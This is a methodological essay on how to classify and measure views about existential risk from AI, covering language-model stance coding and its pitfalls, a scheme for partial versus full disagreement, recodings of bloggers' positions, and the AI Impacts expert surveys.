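Anyone coding posts must also decide how much each one should count. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used a language model to code Reddit posts about data centres, after checking several models against human labels. About 31% of the posts opposed data centres, 12% favoured them and 57% took no stance. Opposing posts made up about 72% of the posts that took a side but drew about 90% of the comments on them (43,946, against 5,154 for favourable posts). The share of comments measures attention rather than agreement, as many of the commenters may have been arguing with the post.

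### Implied views and missing ones

Stances that people state outright are the easiest to classify. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested recent models on 3,006 English examples, each pairing a text with a target. GPT-5.6 chose the dataset's label 78.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8%. Both had their reasoning switched off, so they can probably do better. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task scored 79.3%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the dataset, because each "correct" label is somebody's judgement.

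A harder test used 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, in which a speaker's meaning often depends on earlier replies. GPT-5.6 got about 655 wrong, but only 35 of those errors confused support with opposition. Nearly all the rest were about whether the speaker had taken a stance. Claude Sonnet 5 confused the two sides 101 times, still a small part of its errors. If commentary on AI is similar, a strong model will rarely confuse people who warn of existential risk, like Yudkowsky, with people who dismiss it, like Andreessen. It will more often attribute an opinion to someone who hasn't expressed one, or miss one that a writer only implies.

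All the models in that test also did worse when the target was a full claim instead of a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 78.0 to 70.7. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they contain negations and conditions. Demaree's target statement is a claim of this kind, so scores for simpler targets such as "OpenAI" would overstate how well models can classify stances on it.

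*Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) gives an example of an implied stance. A commenter wrote that if the dire predictions about a Trump presidency began to come true, Justice Ginsburg's comments would seem no less dignified than similar ones from a conservative judge. The dataset labels this comment "against" Ginsburg, but Llama 3.1 classified it as "neutral". The researchers address such errors by having the model first list the phrases that imply a view and then judge what stance each one suggests. However, the model was not clearly wrong here, since the comment could be read as a grudging defence.

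Models can also mistake a report for an endorsement. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), a study of political posts on the social network Bluesky, some errors occurred when a user shared good news about a politician without expressing support. About 65% of errors were failures of interpretation, and the rest came from technical problems such as retrieving the wrong posts. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review, lists implicit reasoning and missing background knowledge as the main remaining difficulties, and notes that models often fail on the same examples that people do.

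Models can also misjudge how strongly a text agrees or disagrees. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) used a small Google model to sort short arguments written by other models into seven steps, from "strongly against" to "strongly for". The model disagreed with a human annotator on 562 of 1,473 texts (38%), mostly by choosing a more extreme label. It exaggerated the strength of many views, but its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out, so its average was nearly right. A model with this bias would code partial disagreement as outright rejection. It could also leave a debate with few neutral labels, like the one on Fridman's podcast, though the models used there were larger and might not have the same bias.

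### When the choice of model changes the finding

The choice of language model can change the result of a classification, and so can the prompt. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) includes a test on attitudes to abortion in which 67.5% of the texts were against, according to human labels. Mistral's estimate was 37.1% when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt. That would have exposed the 17-point gap between these estimates, but researchers needed the human labels to see that both were far too low.

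*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a measure called inter-prompt reliability for part of this problem. The researcher gives the same model several prompts that mean the same thing and calculates how often the labels match. The labels matched less often in tasks that required interpretation. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model, so a prompt that worked in one study needs retesting in another. Researchers in the Swedish op-ed study also tried a language model, but it failed.

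In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion than human labels about 31% of the time, and labels from small models did so about half the time. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

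By trying different models and a few rewordings of the prompt to get a particular answer, the researchers could produce a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. They could reverse a real effect in 68% of cases. No style of prompt did much to prevent this, and the risk was greatest when a result was close to the threshold for significance.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the finding that models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Part of the explanation is that a few errors can distort a comparison between groups if they all fall on one group. Suppose 100 executives and 100 academics each produce one conclusion about AI, and half of each group's conclusions are pessimistic. A model labels every academic correctly but mislabels 15 of the executives' guarded warnings as optimistic. It is right 92.5% of the time,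 but its labels show 50% of academics and only 35% of executives as pessimistic, a statistically significant difference even though the two groups are equally pessimistic.

The other part is a dispute about what counts as an error. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, which Nakamura and colleagues say researchers should stop doing automatically. If a second team of human coders had redone the 37 tasks, some of their conclusions would probably have differed from the originals too, so the 31% probably overstates how much of the error comes from using models. Newer models may also do better, though even very accurate ones led to some wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' study.

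Like Demaree, models have stated views on AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. Almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe. This doesn't prove that they misread sceptics. A researcher could test whether a model does by rewriting each passage to argue the opposite with the same amount of hedging, then checking whether the model makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other.

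For most studies, a modest number of human labels is the best safeguard. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a small sample misses many real effects. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which models disagree, since those are most likely to expose a flaw in the codebook. In the podcast study, people would review about 39 of the 209 conclusions on existential risk if the models disagreed on attitudes as often as they did in the December 2025 version. However, the set is small enough that two people could label all 209.

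## Where partial disagreement ends and explicit disagreement begins

*Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, Grant Demaree's 2022 survey of bloggers, uses "partially disagrees" and "explicitly disagrees" as separate labels, but a writer can do both. Disagreement can be partial or full, depending on how much of a claim the writer rejects, and explicit or implied, depending on how openly the writer rejects it. Someone who writes "AI could kill us all, but nuclear war worries me more" disagrees both partially and explicitly, yet a coder using these labels would have to choose one.

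Asking the two questions separately gives a grid with four cells, shown here with invented examples:

| | The writer states it | The reader infers it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full:** rejects the danger itself | "There is no serious chance that AI will wipe us out." | "To the bunkers! The chatbots are coming!" |
| **Partial:** accepts the danger or leaves it open, but rejects something else | "AI might wipe us out, but pandemics should get the money first." | "Perhaps the robots will get us one day. Anyway, back to pandemics." |

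Only the top left cell represents explicit disagreement about the danger itself. The grid doesn't cover writers who accept everything, can't decide or never address the danger, so they need separate labels.

### Which rejection counts as full

"AI is an existential risk" combines six claims about a catastrophe, namely that it is possible, is likely enough to matter, will come soon, is hard to prevent, ranks high among dangers, and calls for some particular action. Strictly speaking, a person who accepts five of these claims but rejects one has rejected the combined statement, which would leave no room for partial disagreement.

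Counting the claims a writer rejects doesn't work well for separating partial from full disagreement, because some claims depend on others. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible must also think it unlikely and consider it a low priority, so one belief would count as three rejections. Nearly every sceptic will also admit that a catastrophe is conceivable, so a coder who treated that admission as partial acceptance would find almost no full disagreement.

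The most useful way to separate the two is by whether a writer accepts that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter. Writers who accept this but dispute the timing, difficulty, ranking or remedy disagree partially, while those who reject it disagree explicitly, even if they grant that a catastrophe is possible.

"Enough to matter" still needs interpreting. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that it is usually unclear what other philosophers mean when they confidently dismiss AI risk. They may think the risk is negligible, or they may think people should ignore it even though it isn't negligible. On the grid, the first view is full disagreement and the second is partial disagreement.

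When writers say whether the risk matters, the coder should use that judgment to separate partial from explicit disagreement, and use a numerical cutoff only when they don't say. A fixed percentage can't separate the two because people can disagree about whether the same risk matters. Representative Don Beyer thought a 1-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore, but a colleague could accept the same number and not be concerned.

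One reader's reply to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* is easy to classify because it lists objections to the probability separately from objections to the conclusion, which few columnists do. Chappell's argument allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, while the reader assumed it is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade.

### Seven disputed cases, claim by claim

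Demaree's target statement was "Misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks to humanity". The table recodes the seven original labels that are open to dispute, based on what the writers had said by the time of the survey. Brackets mark anything a reader has to infer, and a dash means the passage doesn't address the claim. Like Demaree's labels, the new ones are one reader's judgments.

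| Writer | Possible | Likely enough to matter | Soon | Hard to prevent | Ranks high | Needs action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Investor | yes | (yes) | (yes) | undecided | – | yes |
| Aaronson | (yes) | (yes) | (no) | undecided | no | (yes) |
| Dynomight | (yes) | (yes) | – | – | – | – |
| Nintil | – | (no) | – | – | (no) | – |
| The Scholar's Stage | – | (no) | – | – | (no) | no |
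| Cowen | (yes) | undecided | undecided | – | no | – |
| Galef | – | undecided | – | – | – | – |

Demaree based Bayesian Investor's label on the blogger's even odds that Eric Drexler's approach and ordinary vigilance would suffice, but the blogger sounds fairly worried in the rest of the review. The blogger lists as "important claims" that an intelligence explosion might happen fairly soon and that AI values are hard to align with human ones. The blogger also thinks one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis is the assumption that responsible organisations will develop advanced AI well before anyone else. A poorly funded startup or a lone hacker might be more tempted to gamble on a dangerous design. The blogger calls for a consortium of AI companies to promote safety guidelines.

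The blogger rejects none of the claims and is undecided only about difficulty. The label "partially disagrees" would fit if the target were Yudkowsky's much more pessimistic view, but "accepts the danger, doesn't rank it" is more accurate for Demaree's target.

In his 2017 post, Scott Aaronson placed AI behind authoritarianism, climate change, nuclear war and the loss of Enlightenment norms. However, he was ranking urgent challenges, whereas Demaree's statement is about existential risks. Humanity could survive the loss of Enlightenment norms and perhaps reverse it. If a coder removes that and authoritarianism from the list, AI comes third, which is surely "among the most important". So Aaronson partially and explicitly disagrees that "AI is one of our most urgent problems", but he probably agrees with Demaree's statement.

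His partial welcome of superintelligence is harder to classify because it expresses a preference rather than a prediction. He preferred a hypothetical AI that destroys the galaxy to a delusional autocrat. A person can want the technology sooner while accepting that it may be lethal, so this remark shouldn't count for or against any of the six claims.

Tyler Cowen's case is similar. He openly rejected the claim that AI is the greatest risk by ranking nuclear war far ahead of it. Someone with that view could still rank AI near the top, which is the test the podcast study used. Cowen belongs under partial, stated disagreement if the target claim is that AI ranks first. His position on Demaree's target is unclear.

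Dynomight's label no longer holds if the target is Demaree's own statement rather than Yudkowsky's view. The passage about inventing jobs includes the question "shouldn't we be worried about AI risk?" and the remark that designing those jobs to really reduce the risk is a hard problem. These half-joking remarks show mild agreement, if anything.

Demaree's two cases of explicit disagreement were Nintil and The Scholar's Stage. Both passages suggest full disagreement, but neither states it. Nintil's author endorsed two premises, but the conclusion that AI poses no danger came from the linked Curtis Yarvin essay. Someone can accept the premises and reject the conclusion, as Nintil's author did when withdrawing the endorsement a year later.

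In its footnote on donations to stop Skynet, The Scholar's Stage openly rejects only the donations, though most readers will infer that the author also thinks the danger is absurd. A commenter on *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* read the footnote as a rule of thumb about fundraising, that an elaborate story is no reason to trust people who want your money. That rule is a reason to doubt the people asking, and it would apply equally to a charity whose warnings were true.

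Julia Galef's label, "explicitly ambivalent", is the best supported. She remarked that every specific scenario felt too implausible, but a person can doubt each scenario and still think that one of them could happen. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of 20%. Galef said she didn't know how to engage with the argument, and a coder should take her at her word.

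Of the five writers Demaree counted as disagreeing, two seem to deny the danger, one ranks it below other problems, and two reject nothing. None of the seven states full disagreement outright. In this small group, the most complete rejections also had the least said to support them, so a coder who used "explicit" to mean "strong" would give the most confident label to the cases with the least evidence.

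### Objections that leave the danger standing

Many well-known objections to worrying about AI are also consistent with AI being dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, reconstructs three that they consider the most popular in the media. It sets out each one as numbered premises, so readers can easily see which claim the objection contradicts.

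The Distraction Argument has four premises about the supposed effects of talking about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from the harms AI already causes. Neither the premises nor the conclusion concerns the probability of extinction, so someone with a p(doom) of 50% could accept the whole argument and conclude that campaigners should work more quietly.

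Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. This evidence helps show whether the argument is sound, but a coder only needs to know what its supporters reject. They reject a way of directing attention, and their view of the danger is unknown unless they say more.

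The Argument from Human Frailty is an objection only to a spending priority, on the grounds that curbing recklessness, bias and greed would also curb the danger from AI. People who make the argument in the media often add that serious but non-existential harm is more likely than existential harm, a claim about probability that the formal version doesn't depend on. A coder who recognizes the argument should therefore still check which claims the writer makes.

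Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument risks becoming trivial. If every careless decision by a researcher, company or regulator counts as frailty, then all harm from technology comes from frailty, and the advice to reduce it is too general to act on. Working out which failings matter most might require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument's proponents consider a low priority.

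The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument comes closest to denying the danger. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised of a doomsday computer, "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off.

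This argument rejects the claim that a catastrophe would be hard to prevent. Someone can accept it and still think a catastrophe likely, if they expect people to miss every opportunity to prevent one. Some of the most worried people agree that these opportunities exist. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use a checkpoint, but as Swoboda and colleagues point out, no leading laboratory joined the pause.

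Supporters of this argument grant that superintelligence might arrive with goals that conflict with ours, but only as a hypothetical. A coder who recorded that as a belief would misclassify some thorough sceptics as partial sceptics.

Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute the full arguments to the people they quote, and say they are less concerned with interpreting individuals accurately. Their reconstructions are useful for classifying objections but don't establish what Pinker or Schmidt believes. Schmidt had changed his position by 2023, when he called AI an existential risk, mostly because it could be misused.

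### When the catalogue has a side

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covers far more objections and proposes a distinction that looks much like the one between full and partial disagreement. Its "denialists" dismiss the idea that the dangers exist, while its "skeptics" accept some risk but doubt its extent. But the definitions also describe skeptics as "respectful" and "measured" and denialism as a "public dismissal", so they mix how much someone disagrees with how they express it. A courteous essay arguing that AI can't possibly hurt anyone would fit half of each definition, which is the same problem that Demaree's labels have.

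The survey sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong. That is no surprise from Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Four of its headings correspond roughly to different claims in the bundle:

| Heading in the survey | What the objection usually disputes | Denies the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Crux of Time Illusion | Soon | No |
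| We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry | Whether anyone can know enough to act | No |
| Something Else Takes Priority | Ranks high | No |
| "Something" Is Impossible Illusion | Possible | Often |

Even the last heading is an unreliable guide. It covers Richard Loosemore's view that doomsday scenarios are "logically incoherent", which is full, explicit disagreement, but also predictions that AI won't replace doctors in the near future, which someone could make while expecting extinction in 2060.

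The discussion of timing cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who gave a 90% chance that things would go well by default. Many people would consider the remaining chance of up to 10% that things go badly a good reason to worry. Shah appears among the sceptics because he is more hopeful than Yampolskiy, so a writer's place in such a catalogue depends partly on its authors' own views.

Another objection in the survey is that an AI apocalypse requires a long series of conditions, and the failure of any one would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful, but present harm doesn't show that every condition for extinction will be met. Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, reasons in much the same way as the objection when he multiplies the probabilities of six premises. This kind of reasoning can produce a high or low estimate of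 the risk.

Other lists also group partial disagreement with explicit disagreement. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines *AI Risk Skepticism* as the view that the risks are "overstated or misunderstood", and says sceptics consider the fears "premature or unlikely". This definition covers disagreement about timing as well as probability. It also includes someone who thinks a 90% estimate is overstated but still puts the risk at 10%.

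*List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022) gives five items without sorting them by objection. One is the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. It is a sensible recommendation for someone looking for sceptical arguments, but Yudkowsky argued the other side, so a program that gave every listed author the same label would misclassify him as a sceptic.

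Titles can mislead too. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* says that the belief that sufficiently powerful AI could never pose an existential risk "seems rather silly". Much of its disagreement is about present risk, as "for now" in the title indicates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate how likely it is. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes. This argument gives as much reason to distrust a p(doom) of 0.01% as one of 50%.

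It helps to match each objection to the premise it challenges. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) breaks the case about misaligned AI into steps: people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously, they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain power, so AI will control the future in ways that are bad for people. One listed counterargument, that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals, challenges only the second step. A coder can confidently record which step a writer disputes, even if the writer never says how likely a catastrophe is.

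### Two camps, or too many

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue against the simplest scheme, which has only two labels, one for people who worry about existential risk and one for people who worry about present harms. They call the stereotypes "Alignment" and "Ethics". In the caricature, people in the Alignment camp care about extinction, treat the problem as technical and believe the hype, while people in the Ethics camp care about discrimination and inequality, treat the problem as social and think the hype is unjustified.

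People combine these views freely, along with their answers to other questions that divide them. Bristow and colleagues list several, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Political identity doesn't determine a person's position either, since some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously and others on both sides don't.

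The labels can also do harm. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict, which suggests that sorting people into mutually exclusive groups makes it easier to stereotype them and harder for them to cooperate. It also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something.

They also note that Alignment uses "existential risk" for human extinction, while Ethics also uses "existential" for threats to particular people or communities. This difference could easily spoil a coding study. If an activist writes that automated welfare decisions pose an existential threat to disabled people, a coder searching for the word "existential" would record agreement with a claim about extinction that the activist never made.

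Some writers object to the labels themselves, and could answer a question about a single claim but not pick a camp. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson says his views are "a bit more complicated" than "Against AI Doomerism", the title another podcast gave its interview with him. *On the frustration of agreeing with everyone about AI* (2026) describes having "every major position in my mind", starting with that of the accelerationists.

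Recording each blogger's answer to every claim makes it hard to count how many hold each position. Six claims with four possible answers each (yes, no, undecided or silent) allow 4,096 different profiles, so in a sample of 21 bloggers, almost everyone could have a different one. A reader who wants to know how many deny the danger could get 21 descriptions instead of a number.

Coders also find coarse distinctions easier. The annotators in the 2016 tweet study and the graduate students in *Beyond Polarization* often disagreed, even though neither group had to rate degrees of opposition. Separating full from partial opposition would probably have been harder, because coders would have had to judge the extent of opposition as well as its direction.

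Merging categories improves agreement, though by less than it seems from the raw percentages. Suppose two coders sort 100 writers into "accepts", "partly disagrees" and "denies the danger". They agree on 70 writers, labelling 35 "accepts", 20 "partly disagrees" and 15 "denies the danger". They split between acceptance and partial disagreement on 16 writers, and between partial disagreement and denial on the other 14, with each coder taking the more sceptical view half the time.

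| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three labels fits? | 70% | 0.53 |
| Does the writer deny the danger? | 86% | 0.59 |
| Does the writer accept the whole statement? | 84% | 0.67 |

Merging partial disagreement with acceptance raises raw agreement by 16 points but kappa by only 0.06, because two coders with fewer options match more often by chance. The last question has lower raw agreement but a higher kappa than the one above it, so researchers who chose their categories by raw agreement would pick the wrong pair.

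The grid also has a drawback, since coders have to agree on two judgements. If they agree 80% of the time on how much a writer rejects and 80% on whether the writer states it, and disagreements on one question are unrelated to disagreements on the other, they will choose the same cell for only 64% of writers. Studies should report agreement on the two questions separately, because low agreement on how much is rejected usually calls for a clearer target statement, while low agreement on whether the rejection is stated calls for better rules on what counts as stating something.

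The best compromise is to code each claim separately and then merge the codes to suit the research question. Researchers who start with coarse codes would have to reread everything to split them. This compromise also meets much of Bristow and colleagues' objection, as long as the merged category is named after an answer, such as "denies the danger", and not after a group of people.

### A rule for borderline passages

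The following procedure puts these distinctions into practice:

1. Write down the target statement and the separate claims it contains. Decide in advance how to treat phrases such as "very unlikely" when the writer gives no number.
2. Mark each claim as accepted, rejected, undecided or not addressed. Ignore concessions made for the sake of argument, other people's views that the writer only reports, and remarks about the character of those who worry.
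3. For each mark, copy the words that support it and note whether the writer states the view or the coder has inferred it.
4. Choose the label. A writer who rejects the claim that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter disagrees fully. One who accepts that claim or leaves it open, but rejects another, disagrees partially. One who rejects nothing accepts the statement or is undecided. If the passage never addresses the danger, record that, whatever else it rejects.
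5. Try a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger target. If the label changes, publish it together with the wording on which it depends.

A passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote is a good test case. In April 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País that it was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative" that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, as Geoffrey Hinton and others had warned. She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. She also said that focusing only on existential threats takes attention away from things that are really important now.

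If we use Demaree's target and count "very unlikely" as a rejection unless the writer adds that even a small chance matters, Mitchell rejects the claim about likelihood in her own words. In her remark about values, she disputes the second step in Grace and Young's argument and implies that preventing a catastrophe would be easier than the worriers think. In her remark about focus, she rejects making the subject a high priority. She doesn't address timing, and "very unlikely" doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

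Mitchell's label is full, explicit disagreement, which none of the seven bloggers received. The label would stay the same if the target claim were "AI is the greatest existential risk", but not if it were "AI could conceivably destroy humanity", which Mitchell might well accept. If El País had printed only the remark about focus, the correct code would have been "danger not addressed".

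## What experts say when they are asked directly

Melanie Mitchell told El País that AI was "very unlikely" to destroy humanity, which could mean one chance in 20 or one in a million. Someone classifying her stance from that quote has to guess the number, but a survey researcher can ask her for it.

Formal elicitation starts with a sampling frame, the list of people the organisers could invite, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. The organisers invite people from this list and ask them questions with fixed wording. Respondents give a probability or choose a point on a scale. The response rate is the share of people contacted who answered.

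Surveys avoid several of the coder's problems. They can reach people who would never write about AI risk, whereas eight of Demaree's 21 bloggers had stated no view. All respondents react to a target statement written in advance, and if the organisers give different wordings to random groups, they can measure how much the wording matters. But respondents may make up a number for a question they have never considered, and they usually don't have to give reasons.

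### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted in October 2025, she described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the figures here come from the earlier surveys.

For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, because mentioning extinction might have attracted people worried about it and put off everyone else. In a pilot, many more people answered when offered $50, so the team offered it to everybody. 2,778 people took part, a response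 rate of 15%.

Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
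| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

The second question produced higher answers than the other question without a deadline. It should have produced lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No respondent saw more than one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and the difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 wave had the same pattern. People probably find a catastrophe easier to imagine when the question describes how it would happen.

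All respondents also received a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have held the answers down, even though one might expect a higher figure than in the direct questions because this one assumes very powerful AI and covers more kinds of disaster.

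The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) also compares survey results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median probability that respondents gave the worst outcome was 5% in all three years. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Because so many people answer in round numbers, the median can stay the same while opinion around it changes.

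Answers about timing depended even more on wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Some of the forecasts have already failed. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI did it in less than three, and such achievements helped change Scott Aaronson's mind. This is a good reason to treat the 5% figure for extinction as a record of what researchers thought in October 2023, though it doesn't show that the figure was too low.

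### Did the wrong people answer?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything.

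That assumption appears in only one of the four questions about extinction, the one with the lowest mean. Dietterich's refusal is a more serious concern for the survey, because if many sceptics read the questions and chose not to answer, the remaining respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, the median among everyone contacted would be 5% or more only if at least 49% of the people who didn't answer would also have given it at least 5%. The median would therefore still be at least 5% if that share were 9 percentage points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, but not if it were 20 points lower.

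AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the gap is small. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions on extinction. Only around 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on activists who were eager to take part.

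The last of these points addresses whether the survey drew too many worried people, but Dietterich's case suggests it drew too few sceptics. AI Impacts' only evidence on this is a tiny informal poll, which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. It would fall below 5% if sceptical refusals were about twice as common.

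Known differences in response rates bias the survey's results in both directions. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Adding them would make the sample more representative, but lowering the median on the five-outcome question would take more than 420 extra respondents, all answering below 5%. At the same response rate, recruiting that many would require about 2,800 more invitations.

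Mitchell had ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to respond than junior ones. This may well be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

A response rate of 15% is below the median of 26% in one analysis of 199 surveys, but above the roughly 10% that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect. AI Impacts also points to a later survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which had a response rate of 4%. Response rates alone don't show whether a sample is biased, since a sample of 15% of a field can be more representative than one of 60%.

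Some critics also distrust the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. In reply, Grace told Scientific American that she had written "one of the best pieces" on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. More useful evidence comes from 2022, when AI Impacts tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and got nearly the same response rates. The team also changed other parts of the invitation, so this was not a careful experiment.

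### What a respondent means by 5%

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. The wording about loss of control came closest to specifying a mechanism, and it got the highest answers. Adding more detail might therefore have made the question clearer but also raised the answers further.

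Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts largely accepts this and advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. But Grace argues that even rough estimates are enough to refute the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. She also points out that governments have to rely on somebody's guess when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology.

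These are good reasons to run the survey, but they don't show that people who answer 5% believe the risk is 5%. People who rarely think in probabilities may type a small whole number when they mean "almost impossible". In a study connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

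AI Impacts replies that someone who means "almost impossible" would more naturally answer 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other small risks, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. AI researchers' answers are therefore unlikely to be off by a factor of a million, though a smaller error is possible. The organisers could test for one by showing the lightning example to a random half of the next sample.

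The survey's questions covered "permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, but Scientific American summarised the headlines as saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts lists combining the two outcomes as one of the survey's main weaknesses, because nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between them. Some respondents' written comments mentioned disasters other than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues' distinction between extinction and loss of autonomy therefore matters as much for surveys as for op-eds, and survey respondents have no room to explain which one they mean.

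### Optimists who give extinction a chance

In 2023, 68% of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from very powerful AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to a disaster on the scale of extinction.

A coder would struggle to classify these respondents from their writing. If they wrote op-eds about what they expect to happen, the op-eds would be optimistic and might never mention the 5%. If someone did mention it, a coder could think they had changed their mind and now expected catastrophe. The survey records both beliefs because respondents answer questions about each.

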